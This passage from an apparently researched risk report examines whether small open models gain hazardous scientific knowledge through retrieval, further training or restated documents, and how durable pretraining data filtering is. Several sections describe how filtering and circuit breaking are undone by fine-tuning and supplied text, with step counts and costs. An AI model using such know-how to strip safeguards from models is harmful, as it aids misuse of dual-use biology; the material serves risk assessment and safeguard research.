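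At both sizes, models trained to search scored 21.3 points higher than models answering from memory. *PaperSearchQA* takes this as a sign that the larger model's remaining lead came from the facts it had stored, not from better queries or a better understanding of the results. If that is right, stored knowledge is still useful even when the library contains every answer. But the questions were simple, each answerable from a single abstract, so they would reveal little about a difference in understanding.

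Radha and colleagues tested newer models on 250 questions written by specialists in inertial confinement fusion. A Gemma 4 model scored 34.7 from memory, 48.5 with one retrieval system and 49.4 with another, mainly because retrieval led it to make fewer serious physics errors. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 from memory and at most 64.5 with retrieval, which was not a significant difference. Retrieval closed about half the gap between the small model and the large one. Radha and colleagues think retrieval helps when it supplies knowledge the model lacks, which would explain why the larger model gained little. But large models can lack knowledge too. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, browsing was a main source of improvement in biology.

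Some models just above the limit for "small" now do well at literature search. *SAIL* (2026) lists five, each with 35 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. All five scored between 92% and 95% on LitQA2, a set of questions about biology papers. Most of the eight larger open models tested, which had between 124 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, scored about the same. So many models score near the top that the test can no longer distinguish them. Finding the right papers was harder. The 35-billion-parameter models scored between 23% and 76% on this task, and the larger ones between 8% and 88%. The best of the smaller group, Apodex-1.0-mini, beat seven of the eight larger models. Since scores varied so widely among models of the same size, a developer's training choices must matter a great deal.

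Given these results, the older findings about 7- and 8-billion-parameter models are a poor guide to what a small model can now do with a search tool. A risk assessment that tests a small model only from memory will underestimate what it can do, and one that tests it with a generic library may too.

### Couldn't the user just search?

O'Brien and colleagues object in a footnote that if a search tool can find harmful information for a model, a person could use the same tool directly, so the model would probably give limited uplift.

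The objection is right about the facts themselves, since a fact that anyone can easily look up adds no uplift, whether a small model retrieves it or a large model has memorised it. This makes retrieval look less dangerous, but it also makes a small model's ignorance look less reassuring, because the facts it lacks are often ones a user could find anyway. Missing facts would limit misuse mainly where the information is public in principle but very hard to find.

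One reply is that a model's value lies in selecting, interpreting and applying what a search turns up. There is good evidence that search alone is often not enough. GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, consists of questions that most experts in the subject answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong, even with unrestricted web access. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, QwQ 32B, an open model slightly above the limit for "small", scored 58.1% from memory and 63.1% with retrieval. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model reached 78.8% without a search tool. On questions like these, a model that runs on one graphics card can give non-experts answers that they often can't find with a search engine.

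However, most of that help comes from the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Retrieval added only 5 points to QwQ 32B's score. The reply is therefore a better argument against the general claim that a person with a search engine doesn't need a model than for the idea that retrieval makes a weak model useful. A small model that reasons poorly would be bad at the work that is supposed to make it valuable.

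A small experiment gives an idea of how hard that work is. For the blog post *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick gave several leading models a literature-search tool and one question about how a laboratory method works. Quick, an expert on the method, graded the reports. He found the facts highly accurate, but the grades ranged from 60% to 85%, largely because some models were better at noticing problems in their sources. Several repeated a claim that the method couldn't detect a certain kind of virus, citing a study that hadn't tested for that kind. One question and one grader can't establish much, and none of the open models was small. But if leading models make this mistake, small ones are likely to make it at least as often.

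The benefit also depends on who is searching, since a trained biologist can take over the steps where small models do worst, such as choosing search terms and discarding poor sources. None of these benchmarks compares people who have only a search engine with people who also have a small model. Measuring that difference takes trials with human participants.

### What no search can reach

Some published information is hard for a search tool to obtain. When Lyu and colleagues used Google Search instead of their own library, many of the links led to errors, access restrictions or tests meant to block automated visitors. Useful material such as lecture notes and worked solutions often existed only as PDFs on the web, and their library contained few PDFs. The PubMed records in *PaperSearchQA* average 245 words including the title, so they state a paper's main findings but leave out most of its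 methods. Better tools and full-text libraries could solve many of these problems.

Even a better search tool can't find what nobody has written down. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on four attempts to have AI systems do research on their own, notes that papers present the final set-up and omit the practical knowledge needed to reach it. The systems struggled to predict results, foresee how an experiment might fail and choose sensible comparisons. Those projects were in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer. Papers probably leave out more about wet-laboratory work, where results also depend on materials and manual technique.

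A large model can't have memorised knowledge that was never written down, but it may be better than a small model at guessing it, because it has learned from more related cases and can reason about them. A search tool would do little to remove that advantage. So a small model that matches a large one on fact questions when given a search tool could still fall well behind on troubleshooting questions like those in SecureBio's virology test.

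### Offline libraries and search logs

A search tool can work offline, and this need not make a model's answers worse. The abstracts in *PaperSearchQA* take up 23 GB and their keyword index 2.6 GB, so both fit easily on a laptop. The embedding index takes 93 GB and needs two data-centre graphics cards, but it changed scores by less than 2 points. Lyu and colleagues' much broader library needs 456 GB of memory, more than any ordinary computer has. A compressed version needs 125 GB and lowered the 8B model's average by 1 point. The model averaged 55.1 with the full version, compared with 51.3 with Google Search.

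A company that provides live search can log the queries and could in principle notice a worrying pattern, although it would not see the user's original question or what the model did with the results. When the model and the library are on the same machine, no outside company receives the queries. Monitoring search services can therefore reduce the risk from open models only for users who depend on live search.

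## Can further training on specialist text put the knowledge in?

Anyone who downloads an open model can try to add missing facts to its weights by training it further, so that it doesn't need a library to search. Even a 7-billion-parameter model should have room for the facts of a narrow field, but getting it to learn them is difficult. Early attempts mostly went badly. Since 2024, though, researchers have taught small models the contents of modest document collections, in some cases as well as if the documents were in the prompt.

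### What different kinds of training change

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make good answers to example requests more likely. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) explains that fine-tuning this way improves the general quality of a model's answers but doesn't necessarily teach it new facts. According to *Gradual Learning* (2024), many researchers think that models get most of their facts from pretraining, the original training on huge amounts of text, and that fine-tuning mainly affects style and how well a model uses what it already knows.

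Continued pretraining repeats the original task, predicting the next piece of text, on documents from one field. The model has to predict the facts in those documents, so it can store new ones the same way it stored the old ones.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a checker scores the attempts. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), whose chemistry model is described in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, used a common version in which the model tries each problem several times. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

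$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)},$$

and training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. When every attempt fails, none is better than the average, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns essentially nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen a skill that a model already shows now and then, as long as a program can check the answers. It is a poor way to teach an obscure fact that the model would never guess.

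### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Fine-tuning can add facts if it goes on long enough, but it may also cause the model to make errors elsewhere. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked one of Google's PaLM 2 models a large set of factual questions and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly in many attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

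The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Stopping training when the model did best on held-out questions avoided the harm, but by then it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. When the researchers trained it only on unknown facts until it had learned them all, its accuracy on other questions fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8%. On questions that the original model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

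A simple equation fitted the results across all the training sets:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model had learned, each as a share of the whole training set. Learning unfamiliar facts did about as much harm as learning familiar ones did good. One possible mechanism appears in later work that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews: once a model has learned a new fact, it becomes more likely to give that fact's answer in contexts where it is irrelevant.

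A model fine-tuned crudely on a list of specialist facts could therefore be worse for a novice than the original. But the experiment presented each fact as a short question and answer and repeated it up to 50 times. Newer methods present each fact in many different ways and seem to cause less of this harm.

### Why one reading is not enough

A model that reads a fact once, or many times in the same words, tends to learn the wording better than the fact. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that requires "B is A", a failure known as the "reversal curse". Popular subjects avoid this problem because textbooks, lecture notes, forum posts and news stories on the web each connect the facts differently, but a specialist finding may appear in a single paper. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Synthetic continued pretraining* that a model needs hundreds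 to thousands of varied presentations of a fact to learn it.

Their solution was to have a language model write the missing variety. It restated a small collection of documents many times over, each time discussing how different people, places or ideas in a document were related, and a small model then trained on the restatements. This adds no new information in principle, so it may seem odd that it works. Yang and colleagues explain it with a simplified mathematical model in which knowledge consists of links between things. Suppose a document links A to B in one place and B to C in another. A model that only memorises will store those two links but not the link from A to C, which the restatements spell out. After $t$ rounds of restating, the share of all possible links that the model knows is approximately

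$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\Big(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the share of links that the documents state outright, $C$ sets how many more can be deduced from them, and $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of those further links that restating reaches at rate $a_k$. Restating reaches easy links sooner than hard ones, and the curve levels off at $p+C$, so restating can't add links that the documents don't imply.

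### Training compared with retrieval

In 2023, retrieval was clearly better than further training. Ovadia and colleagues wrote 910 questions about events in the United States that happened after three 7-billion-parameter models finished their training. Continued pretraining on the relevant Wikipedia text raised Mistral 7B's score only from 48.1% to 50.4%, and Llama 2 7B's score fell from 35.3% to 21.9%. Training on ten paraphrases of each passage brought the scores to 58.8% for Mistral and 39.2% for Llama. Retrieval without continued pretraining gave 87.5% and 58.5%.

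Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap the following year. They took 265 articles and short books, about 1.3 million tokens, and used GPT-4 to expand them into 455 million tokens of restatements. After training on this text, Llama 3 8B's score on questions about the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%, more than 80% of the gain from retrieval. Training on the original text alone made the model worse. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the same questions from memory, so the small model must have learned much of what it knew from the documents rather than from GPT-4's general knowledge.

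Three later studies closed most of the remaining gap. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) had the model devise its own ways of studying each document. *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that a few fixed styles of rewriting did at least as well as more elaborate methods once there was enough text. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combined rewritten documents with practice questions. Each row of the table gives the result for one model and one collection.

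| Study | Model | Material to learn | From memory, before (%) | From memory, after training (%) | Untrained model with the text or retrieval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Mistral 7B | News events | 48.1 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 265 articles and books | 39.5 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Wikipedia pages on obscure facts | 7.4 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
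| Tang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | 200 Wikipedia passages | 31.3 | 91.3 | 91.4 |
| Han and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 400 clinical documents | – | 71.2 | 70.0 |

Han and colleagues' models beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and test. Part of the gain came from learning how to recall: practice questions about clinical documents improved a model's answers about an unrelated collection of stories, although questions about the stories themselves helped more. Training that adds facts and training that changes behaviour are therefore not entirely separate.

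The new methods also seem to cause fewer false statements than Gekhman and colleagues' results would suggest. Yang and colleagues asked their trained model to summarise the articles from memory. When they asked for more detail, false claims increased only slightly, to about the level of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model trained on the original text alone added many false claims and few correct ones.

Someone who has the documents to train on could also give them to the model to read, so it makes little practical difference if training beats retrieval by a point or two. Training and retrieval are more useful together. On the clinical documents, Han and colleagues' trained Llama model scored 80.3% with retrieval, 10 points more than the untrained model with the same search system. In 2023, however, Ovadia and colleagues found that training made retrieval less effective on news events. If the newer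 result holds more widely, a risk assessment that tests search and training separately will underestimate what a small model can do with both.

### From a few documents to a whole field

Most of these collections are tiny compared with a scientific literature. Yang and colleagues' collection has 1.3 million tokens, less than a hundredth as many as the dual-use biology collection in the earlier worked example. Recall of the original facts dropped substantially when Lin and colleagues made their training material 16 times larger by adding other Wikipedia pages, even though the enlarged set was still under 2% of Wikipedia. Much longer training, with more general text mixed in, restored recall.

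WikiExpert is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on restatements of all of Wikipedia. The training raised its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, from 7.3% to 23.5%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion scored 24.9%. On Natural Questions, a test of more ordinary facts, WikiExpert gained only 2 points and stayed about 9 points behind DeepSeek-V3.

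This comes close to refuting the first premise of the argument, that small models store fewer rare facts than large ones. The premise still holds for models with similar training. In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues' method brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 66% and a 70-billion-parameter one to 77%. But WikiExpert shows that a developer can give a small model unusually good knowledge of a chosen body of text, so a low parameter count alone is weak evidence that a model doesn't know a particular subject.

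Size also affects how much training a model needs. Han and colleagues estimated how much synthetic text four models from the same family would need to match retrieval: about 100 times the original text for a model with 14 billion parameters, 142 times for 8 billion, 177 times for 4 billion and 813 times for 1.7 billion. These estimates extrapolate from fitted curves beyond the amounts the researchers tested, so the last one is especially uncertain. The amount of text needed seems to vary modestly between 4 and 14 billion parameters and rise steeply below 4 billion.

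Nearly all these tests consist of questions about what particular documents say, and answering them is much easier than working as an expert in the field. There is some evidence that trained models can combine facts. Tang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5 7B's score from 60.9% to 86.6% on questions that draw on several news articles. But none of the studies tested whether a model could use what it had learned to plan an experiment or find out why one had failed.

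### Medical models

Medicine has the longest record of adapting general models to a specialist field, and the results are disappointing. Developers continued pretraining open models such as Llama 2 on medical papers and guidelines, and usually reported better exam scores. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten of these medical models, five with 7 or 8 billion parameters and five with 70 billion, with the exact models they came from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, because a prompt that suits the medical version can make the original look worse than it is. They counted only statistically significant differences.

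On questions about medical knowledge, with three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models beat their original models in 12.4% of comparisons, tied in 49.4% and lost in 38.2%. An earlier version of the study, *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), found almost the same rates. Only BioMistral 7B consistently beat its original on these questions, and its scores were still fairly low. On questions about patients' notes, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons and lost 56.7%.

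Extra training had apparently made some of the medical models worse at answering in the expected form while leaving their knowledge much the same, which probably explains many of their losses. When Jeong and colleagues forced every model to reply with an answer letter, the medical models' losses on the knowledge questions fell from 38.2% to 14.6%, while their wins stayed at about 11%. Fine-tuning each pair on the exam questions gave the medical models a small advantage, 1.6% on average, but none on patients' notes.

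Meditron 7B didn't win a single comparison on medical knowledge, but not for lack of text. By Yang and colleagues' count, its developers used 46.7 billion tokens of medical text, about a hundred times as much as Yang and colleagues' synthetic collection. One likely reason is that the original models had already seen much of the same material, since medical papers are all over the web. Another is that the exams test widely taught medicine, which the original models had already learned through repetition, while Yang and colleagues asked about documents that the model hardly knew.

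These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the gains on clinical documents in 2026 show that better methods can teach a small model specific medical material. The older results still show that a model with a specialist name may not have specialist knowledge. They also give little reason to think that simply training a small model on more published biology would make it much more knowledgeable. This conclusion doesn't extend to training on rare documents restated in many forms.

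### Chemistry models

Further training has had clearer success in chemistry, but on narrow tasks. Narayanan and colleagues at FutureHouse, a research organisation, built ether0 from a general model with 24 billion parameters. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 640,730 problems, such as changing a molecule to make it more soluble, predicting the product of a reaction or working out a structure from a formula. They did not continue its pretraining on chemistry texts. Ether0 beat leading general models and human experts on molecule-design tasks.

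The model gained a set of skills but showed little sign of broader knowledge. The answer to every problem was a molecule or a reaction, which a program could check or compare with a known result. Narayanan and colleagues distinguish these problems from tests such as GPQA, which they think mainly measure chemical knowledge. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, solved fewer than 1% of the problems on many of the tasks, so knowing a lot of chemistry evidently doesn't guarantee these skills. A small specialist model can therefore be better than a large general one at one part of a chemist's work without knowing more chemistry overall.

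Google's TxGemma is a family of models for drug development with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning them from Gemma 2 on about 7 million examples covering 66 tasks. One typical task is to predict whether a given molecule crosses from the blood into the brain. Depending on the task, the model answers by choosing one of two options or by giving a number or a molecule. The 27-billion-parameter model did about as well as or better than the best earlier general-purpose drug model on 64 tasks, including 45 where it did better. Compared with the best specialised program for each task, it did about as well or better on 50, including 26 where it did better.

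This was narrow too. Wang and colleagues say that training only on such questions limited the model's ability to hold a conversation, so they trained separate chat versions on a mixture that was 70% general instruction data. The paper also reports large gains on graduate-level chemistry questions and on Humanity's Last Exam, but these are not evidence of what a small model knows, because they come from Agentic-Tx, which runs on Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 and can call TxGemma as one of 18 tools.

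These skills are dual-use. A drug developer would normally discard a compound predicted to be toxic, but someone with harmful aims could use the same prediction to select it. Wang and colleagues present open release as a benefit because it lets researchers adapt the models to their own data. However, neither model's specialist training rewarded detailed laboratory procedure or troubleshooting, which a novice would need most, so such a model would probably be more useful to a trained chemist.

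### What it costs

Han and colleagues estimate their most compute-intensive run at 18.5 hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre processor. The run taught an 8-billion-parameter model a collection of text about as long as a dozen novels. The estimate assumes about $1.3\times10^{20}$ arithmetic operations at the chip's top advertised speed, with no overhead. Real runs are much slower, but even at ten times the estimate, renting the hardware would cost hundreds of dollars, so one person with machine-learning skills could afford to do it.

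Training on a specialist literature a hundred times larger would cost tens of thousands of dollars if cost grew in proportion to size, and perhaps more, because recall fell as Lin and colleagues enlarged their collection. A university group or a small company could pay for that. Ether0 needed more. Its last stage alone used 384 H100s for four days, or nearly 37,000 processor-hours. WikiExpert was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which takes almost 3,000 times as much computation as Han and colleagues' own run, according to their formula. That would probably cost more than a million dollars and require the budget of a well-funded company or a state.

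Writing the restatements used to be a large part of the expense but has become cheaper. Tang and colleagues got slightly better results with the open model gpt-oss-120b than Yang and colleagues had with GPT-4 Turbo, at about a fiftieth of the price per token. It is less clear how capable the model that writes the restatements must be. Lin and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter model learned more from its own restatements than from those of a 70-billion-parameter model, whereas Han and colleagues found that using a larger model to write them helped considerably.

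Money is therefore a weak barrier for a competent team that wants to teach a small model a limited body of text. Skill is a stronger barrier. A novice would struggle to prepare the material, run the training and tell whether it had worked, but wouldn't need to do any of this if someone else had already published the trained model. The text itself is the remaining constraint, because every method here depends on documents that contain or at least imply the knowledge.

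## What happens when the knowledge is left out on purpose?

Data filtering removes documents on a hazardous subject before training starts. To measure how much those documents matter, researchers can train two models of the same size in the same way, one on the filtered data and one on the full data. This comes closer to a controlled experiment than comparing a small model with a large one, which can't isolate the effect of missing knowledge because the two usually differ in reasoning and training as well. Researchers can then try to restore the missing knowledge to the filtered model to see how long the effect of filtering lasts.

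### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues, at the non-profit research group EleutherAI and at AISI, ran the most complete experiment of this kind. For their Deep Ignorance study, they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion included more scientific and instructional material. One model was trained on the full text. For the others, they removed most of the text on dual-use biology and repeated a little of the remaining text to reach the same total.

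The filter had two stages. A keyword search flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary, and a small text classifier could then review those documents and restore the harmless ones. At the strong setting, the researchers skipped the review and discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in the last part. At a weaker setting, they used the classifier in the last part only and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

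Leaving out the text greatly reduced the models' knowledge of this one subject but had very little effect on their other abilities. On WMDP biology questions shown without answer options, the unfiltered model scored 36.3%, while the filtered models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects in MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, and on tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

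### Putting the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to make up for the missing knowledge in three ways. They first fine-tuned the filtered models on the dual-use biology papers from the earlier worked example. After 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, the filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

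One such safeguard is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. But it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, while the same fine-tuning had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This is probably because circuit breaking only suppresses knowledge that is still in the weights, whereas the filtered models never learned it.

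Filtering gave no protection when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions about the abstracts of biology papers, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts, but because the questions were designed to be easy with the text, the result doesn't show that the models could do anything more demanding with it. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, so a model with both safeguards at first looked well protected.

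That protection failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the papers and also gave it the relevant abstract. None of the defences they had tried stopped it from answering. Anyone who downloads an open model can combine the two approaches in the same way.

The researchers also tried teaching a model falsehoods in place of the missing facts. They had Claude rewrite the specialist documents to be subtly wrong in one version and radically wrong in another, and mixed the results into the last part of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that even false text about biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to pick out likely answers, which would mean that the scores partly measure skilful guessing rather than knowledge.

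### How strong the evidence is

Resistance to 10,000 steps of training is limited protection. Those steps used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of each model's original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs about $50 in computing. They describe the safeguard as reversible for under $100, although the run they priced did not fully reverse it.

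Finding the right text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are fairly harmless stand-ins for hazardous material. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting truly hazardous documents might require expertise much harder to obtain. They add that nobody knows how the effort of building such a collection relates to the harm a model could do after training on it.

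O'Brien and colleagues also used fairly basic training. They trained on the papers as written, in two passes, and small models learn new facts poorly that way. They say stronger attacks than theirs probably exist, so their result is a lower bound on what a capable team could recover.

The researchers trained the models only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on the full WMDP biology test, and did not train them to follow instructions. On the strictest version of the test, the unfiltered model scored only about 11 points above chance and below OLMo-2 7B, so there was little knowledge to remove. Filtering might be less complete for a model trained on far more text, because the same facts would appear in more places. Every test of hazardous knowledge used multiple-choice questions or a variant of them, not practical tasks.

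Filtering also seems to work better on some targets than others. Other researchers filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a general tendency, such as toxicity, doesn't depend on precise information, while a scientific fact comes from a few documents that a filter can catch. By the same logic, filtering should barely weaken general scientific reasoning, which a model learns from a huge range of harmless text.

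### Biological sequence models

Developers have also filtered the training data of models that learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. These models predict missing or upcoming parts of a sequence, much as a language model predicts words, and biologists use them to estimate what a mutation will do or to design new molecules. Many are small compared with language models, and developers usually release their weights.

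Evo 2 is an open DNA model with versions of 1, 7 and 40 billion parameters. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined how well this worked in the 7-billion-parameter version. Their framework, BioRiskEval, tests how well a model predicts the sequences of human viruses, how well it ranks the effects of mutations that laboratories have measured, and how much its internal activity reveals about a virus's virulence.

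Fine-tuning quickly restored some of the model's ability to predict sequences. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned it on a group of related viruses but held back one species. After 50 steps, which took 0.72 hours of processor time on an H100, the model predicted the missing species about as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its own training data. It improved much less on more distantly related viruses. When they held back a whole genus, the category above species, 1,000 steps reduced prediction error by about 20% in one case, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in the other.

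The filtered model began with almost no ability to rank mutations. The correlation between its rankings and the laboratory measurements was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. After 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 H100-hours, the correlation was 0.164, close to that of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. Renting that much computing costs a little over $100.

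Wei and colleagues reached nearly the same level without changing the model. They used a probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activity, and got a correlation of 0.159. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, a Princeton CITP blog post about the study, interprets this as a sign that harmful knowledge may persist in the model's hidden layers.

"Persist" may be too strong a word. The researchers fitted the probe to 5,600 mutations whose effects laboratories had already measured, so part of the information came from those measurements. With the same procedure, Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score. On virulence, Evo 2's best correlation was 0.46, 77% higher than Llama's, but the test covered only 369 examples from one kind of virus. Evo 2 had evidently learned something relevant from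 the genomes it was trained on, but this was probably patterns that many organisms share rather than facts about the excluded viruses.

In a second study of the same model, fine-tuning restored even less of the missing ability. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 human viruses and tested it on 12 others. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sequence, fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control version fine-tuned on harmless viruses of bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference was not statistically significant. They also tested how well the model predicted which mutations would help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, while an existing tool built for the purpose scored 0.8. Undoing the filter therefore added little marginal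 risk in this case, because anyone who wanted such predictions would do better with the existing tool.

The research organisation GovAI writes in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that the two Evo 2 studies show filtering slows down or deters adversaries but doesn't block them. It also notes that retraining a model in this way has historically taken time and skill.

Neither study could compare Evo 2 with an unfiltered version, because none exists. Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for protein models by training ESM-2 designs, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered the correlation between predicted and measured effects of viral mutations by 0.124, while performance on non-viral proteins barely changed. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored average performance to the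 unfiltered model's level. The most expensive recovery took between 12 and 20 H100-hours, or less than $80. The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable.

### Why the results differ

The language models in the Deep Ignorance study still lacked the omitted knowledge after 10,000 steps of training, whereas Evo 2 regained one ability within 50 steps, probably because the two kinds of model were missing different kinds of knowledge. A language model has to learn an arbitrary fact, such as which mutations appeared in a certain experiment, separately because it can't be deduced from other facts in the field. Related viruses share ancestry and many features, so a sequence model that learns about one species also learns a good deal about its relatives. The weak transfer between genera fits this explanation, as does Maiwald and colleagues' finding that removing some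 viral families affected predictions about those families but left predictions about others nearly unchanged.

The recovery target researchers choose matters at least as much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) trained models of 254 million parameters on Wikipedia without its biology articles, then counted how much biology text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical pages from educational web text, then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a medical database. The table lists both papers' results with the others. The token count for the protein model is estimated from the amount of computation.

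| Study | Largest model tested | Target for recovery | Training on the missing subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9B, language | Unfiltered model's answers to biology questions | Not reached after 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254M, language | Unfiltered model's predictions of biology articles | 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03B, language | Unfiltered model's predictions of medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
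| Maiwald and colleagues | 3B, protein | Unfiltered model's predictions of viral proteins | About 0.8–1.3 billion tokens |
| Wei and colleagues | 7B, DNA | Ranking of mutations by a different model, ESM 2 | Nearly reached after 2,000 steps |

The token counts from Shilov and colleagues and from Glarou and Jaggi differ by a factor of almost a thousand, although both teams filtered text and measured recovery in the same way. Glarou and Jaggi probably set a much easier target. Their unfiltered model was trained on educational web pages, so the style and vocabulary of medical papers were partly new to it too, and a little training on such papers would let a filtered model catch up without learning much medicine. The unfiltered model in the Wikipedia experiment was trained on other articles of the same kind as the test articles. Answering factual questions is an even harder target, because a model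 can learn to predict most of the words in a paper long before it can recall the paper's findings.

The target for Evo 2 was also fairly easy. Maiwald and colleagues note that ESM-2 models are relatively poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations, so matching one doesn't show that Evo 2 regained all the ability it would have had if nothing had been left out of its training data.

The table also gives reason to doubt that filtering lasts longer in language models than in biological ones. The largest protein model needed several times more tokens to recover than O'Brien and colleagues gave their language models. The comparison is rough, because protein tokens and English tokens don't carry the same amount of information. But nobody has shown that a filtered language model would still lack the knowledge after a billion tokens of relevant text. A firmer difference is that the protein sequences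 are mostly public and ready to use, while a good collection of hazardous documents would take expert work to assemble.

### What imperfect filters let through

Filtering depends on recognising the right documents among hundreds of millions. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an Anthropic experiment that targeted CBRN information in general. They trained medium-sized models in pairs, one with the documents that a classifier had marked as harmful and one without them. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose.

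Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and the filter removed a third of that margin, leaving two-thirds of the measured knowledge in place. Because the unfiltered model scored so little above chance, the result is hard to extend to stronger models. The paper also leaves resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

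One of their side results shows that good filters are hard to design. They compared several classifiers on artificial documents, and the most accurate was a large model that followed written instructions about what counts as harmful. But when they added a classifier of this type as a second check on the real training data, the filter stopped working, and the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly. They suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. A developer's figure for classifier accuracy is therefore weak evidence of what the finished model will know.

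A filter can miss dangerous documents or remove harmless ones. Shilov and colleagues report that the classifier in the Deep Ignorance study caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Missed documents are the greater safety risk. In a simple test with stories in two languages, the same researchers tried to keep a model from learning Spanish and found that filtering became much less effective when even a small share of the Spanish stories got through.

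Two newer methods try to limit the damage from missed documents by storing hazardous knowledge in a separate part of the model, which the developer deletes after training. Shilov and colleagues let documents labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject change only a reserved set of parameters. In their test with stories in two languages, unlabelled Spanish stories also mostly changed those parameters, probably because the model had already begun to handle Spanish there. The method worked better than filtering when labels were unreliable, but in the Wikipedia experiment it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient.

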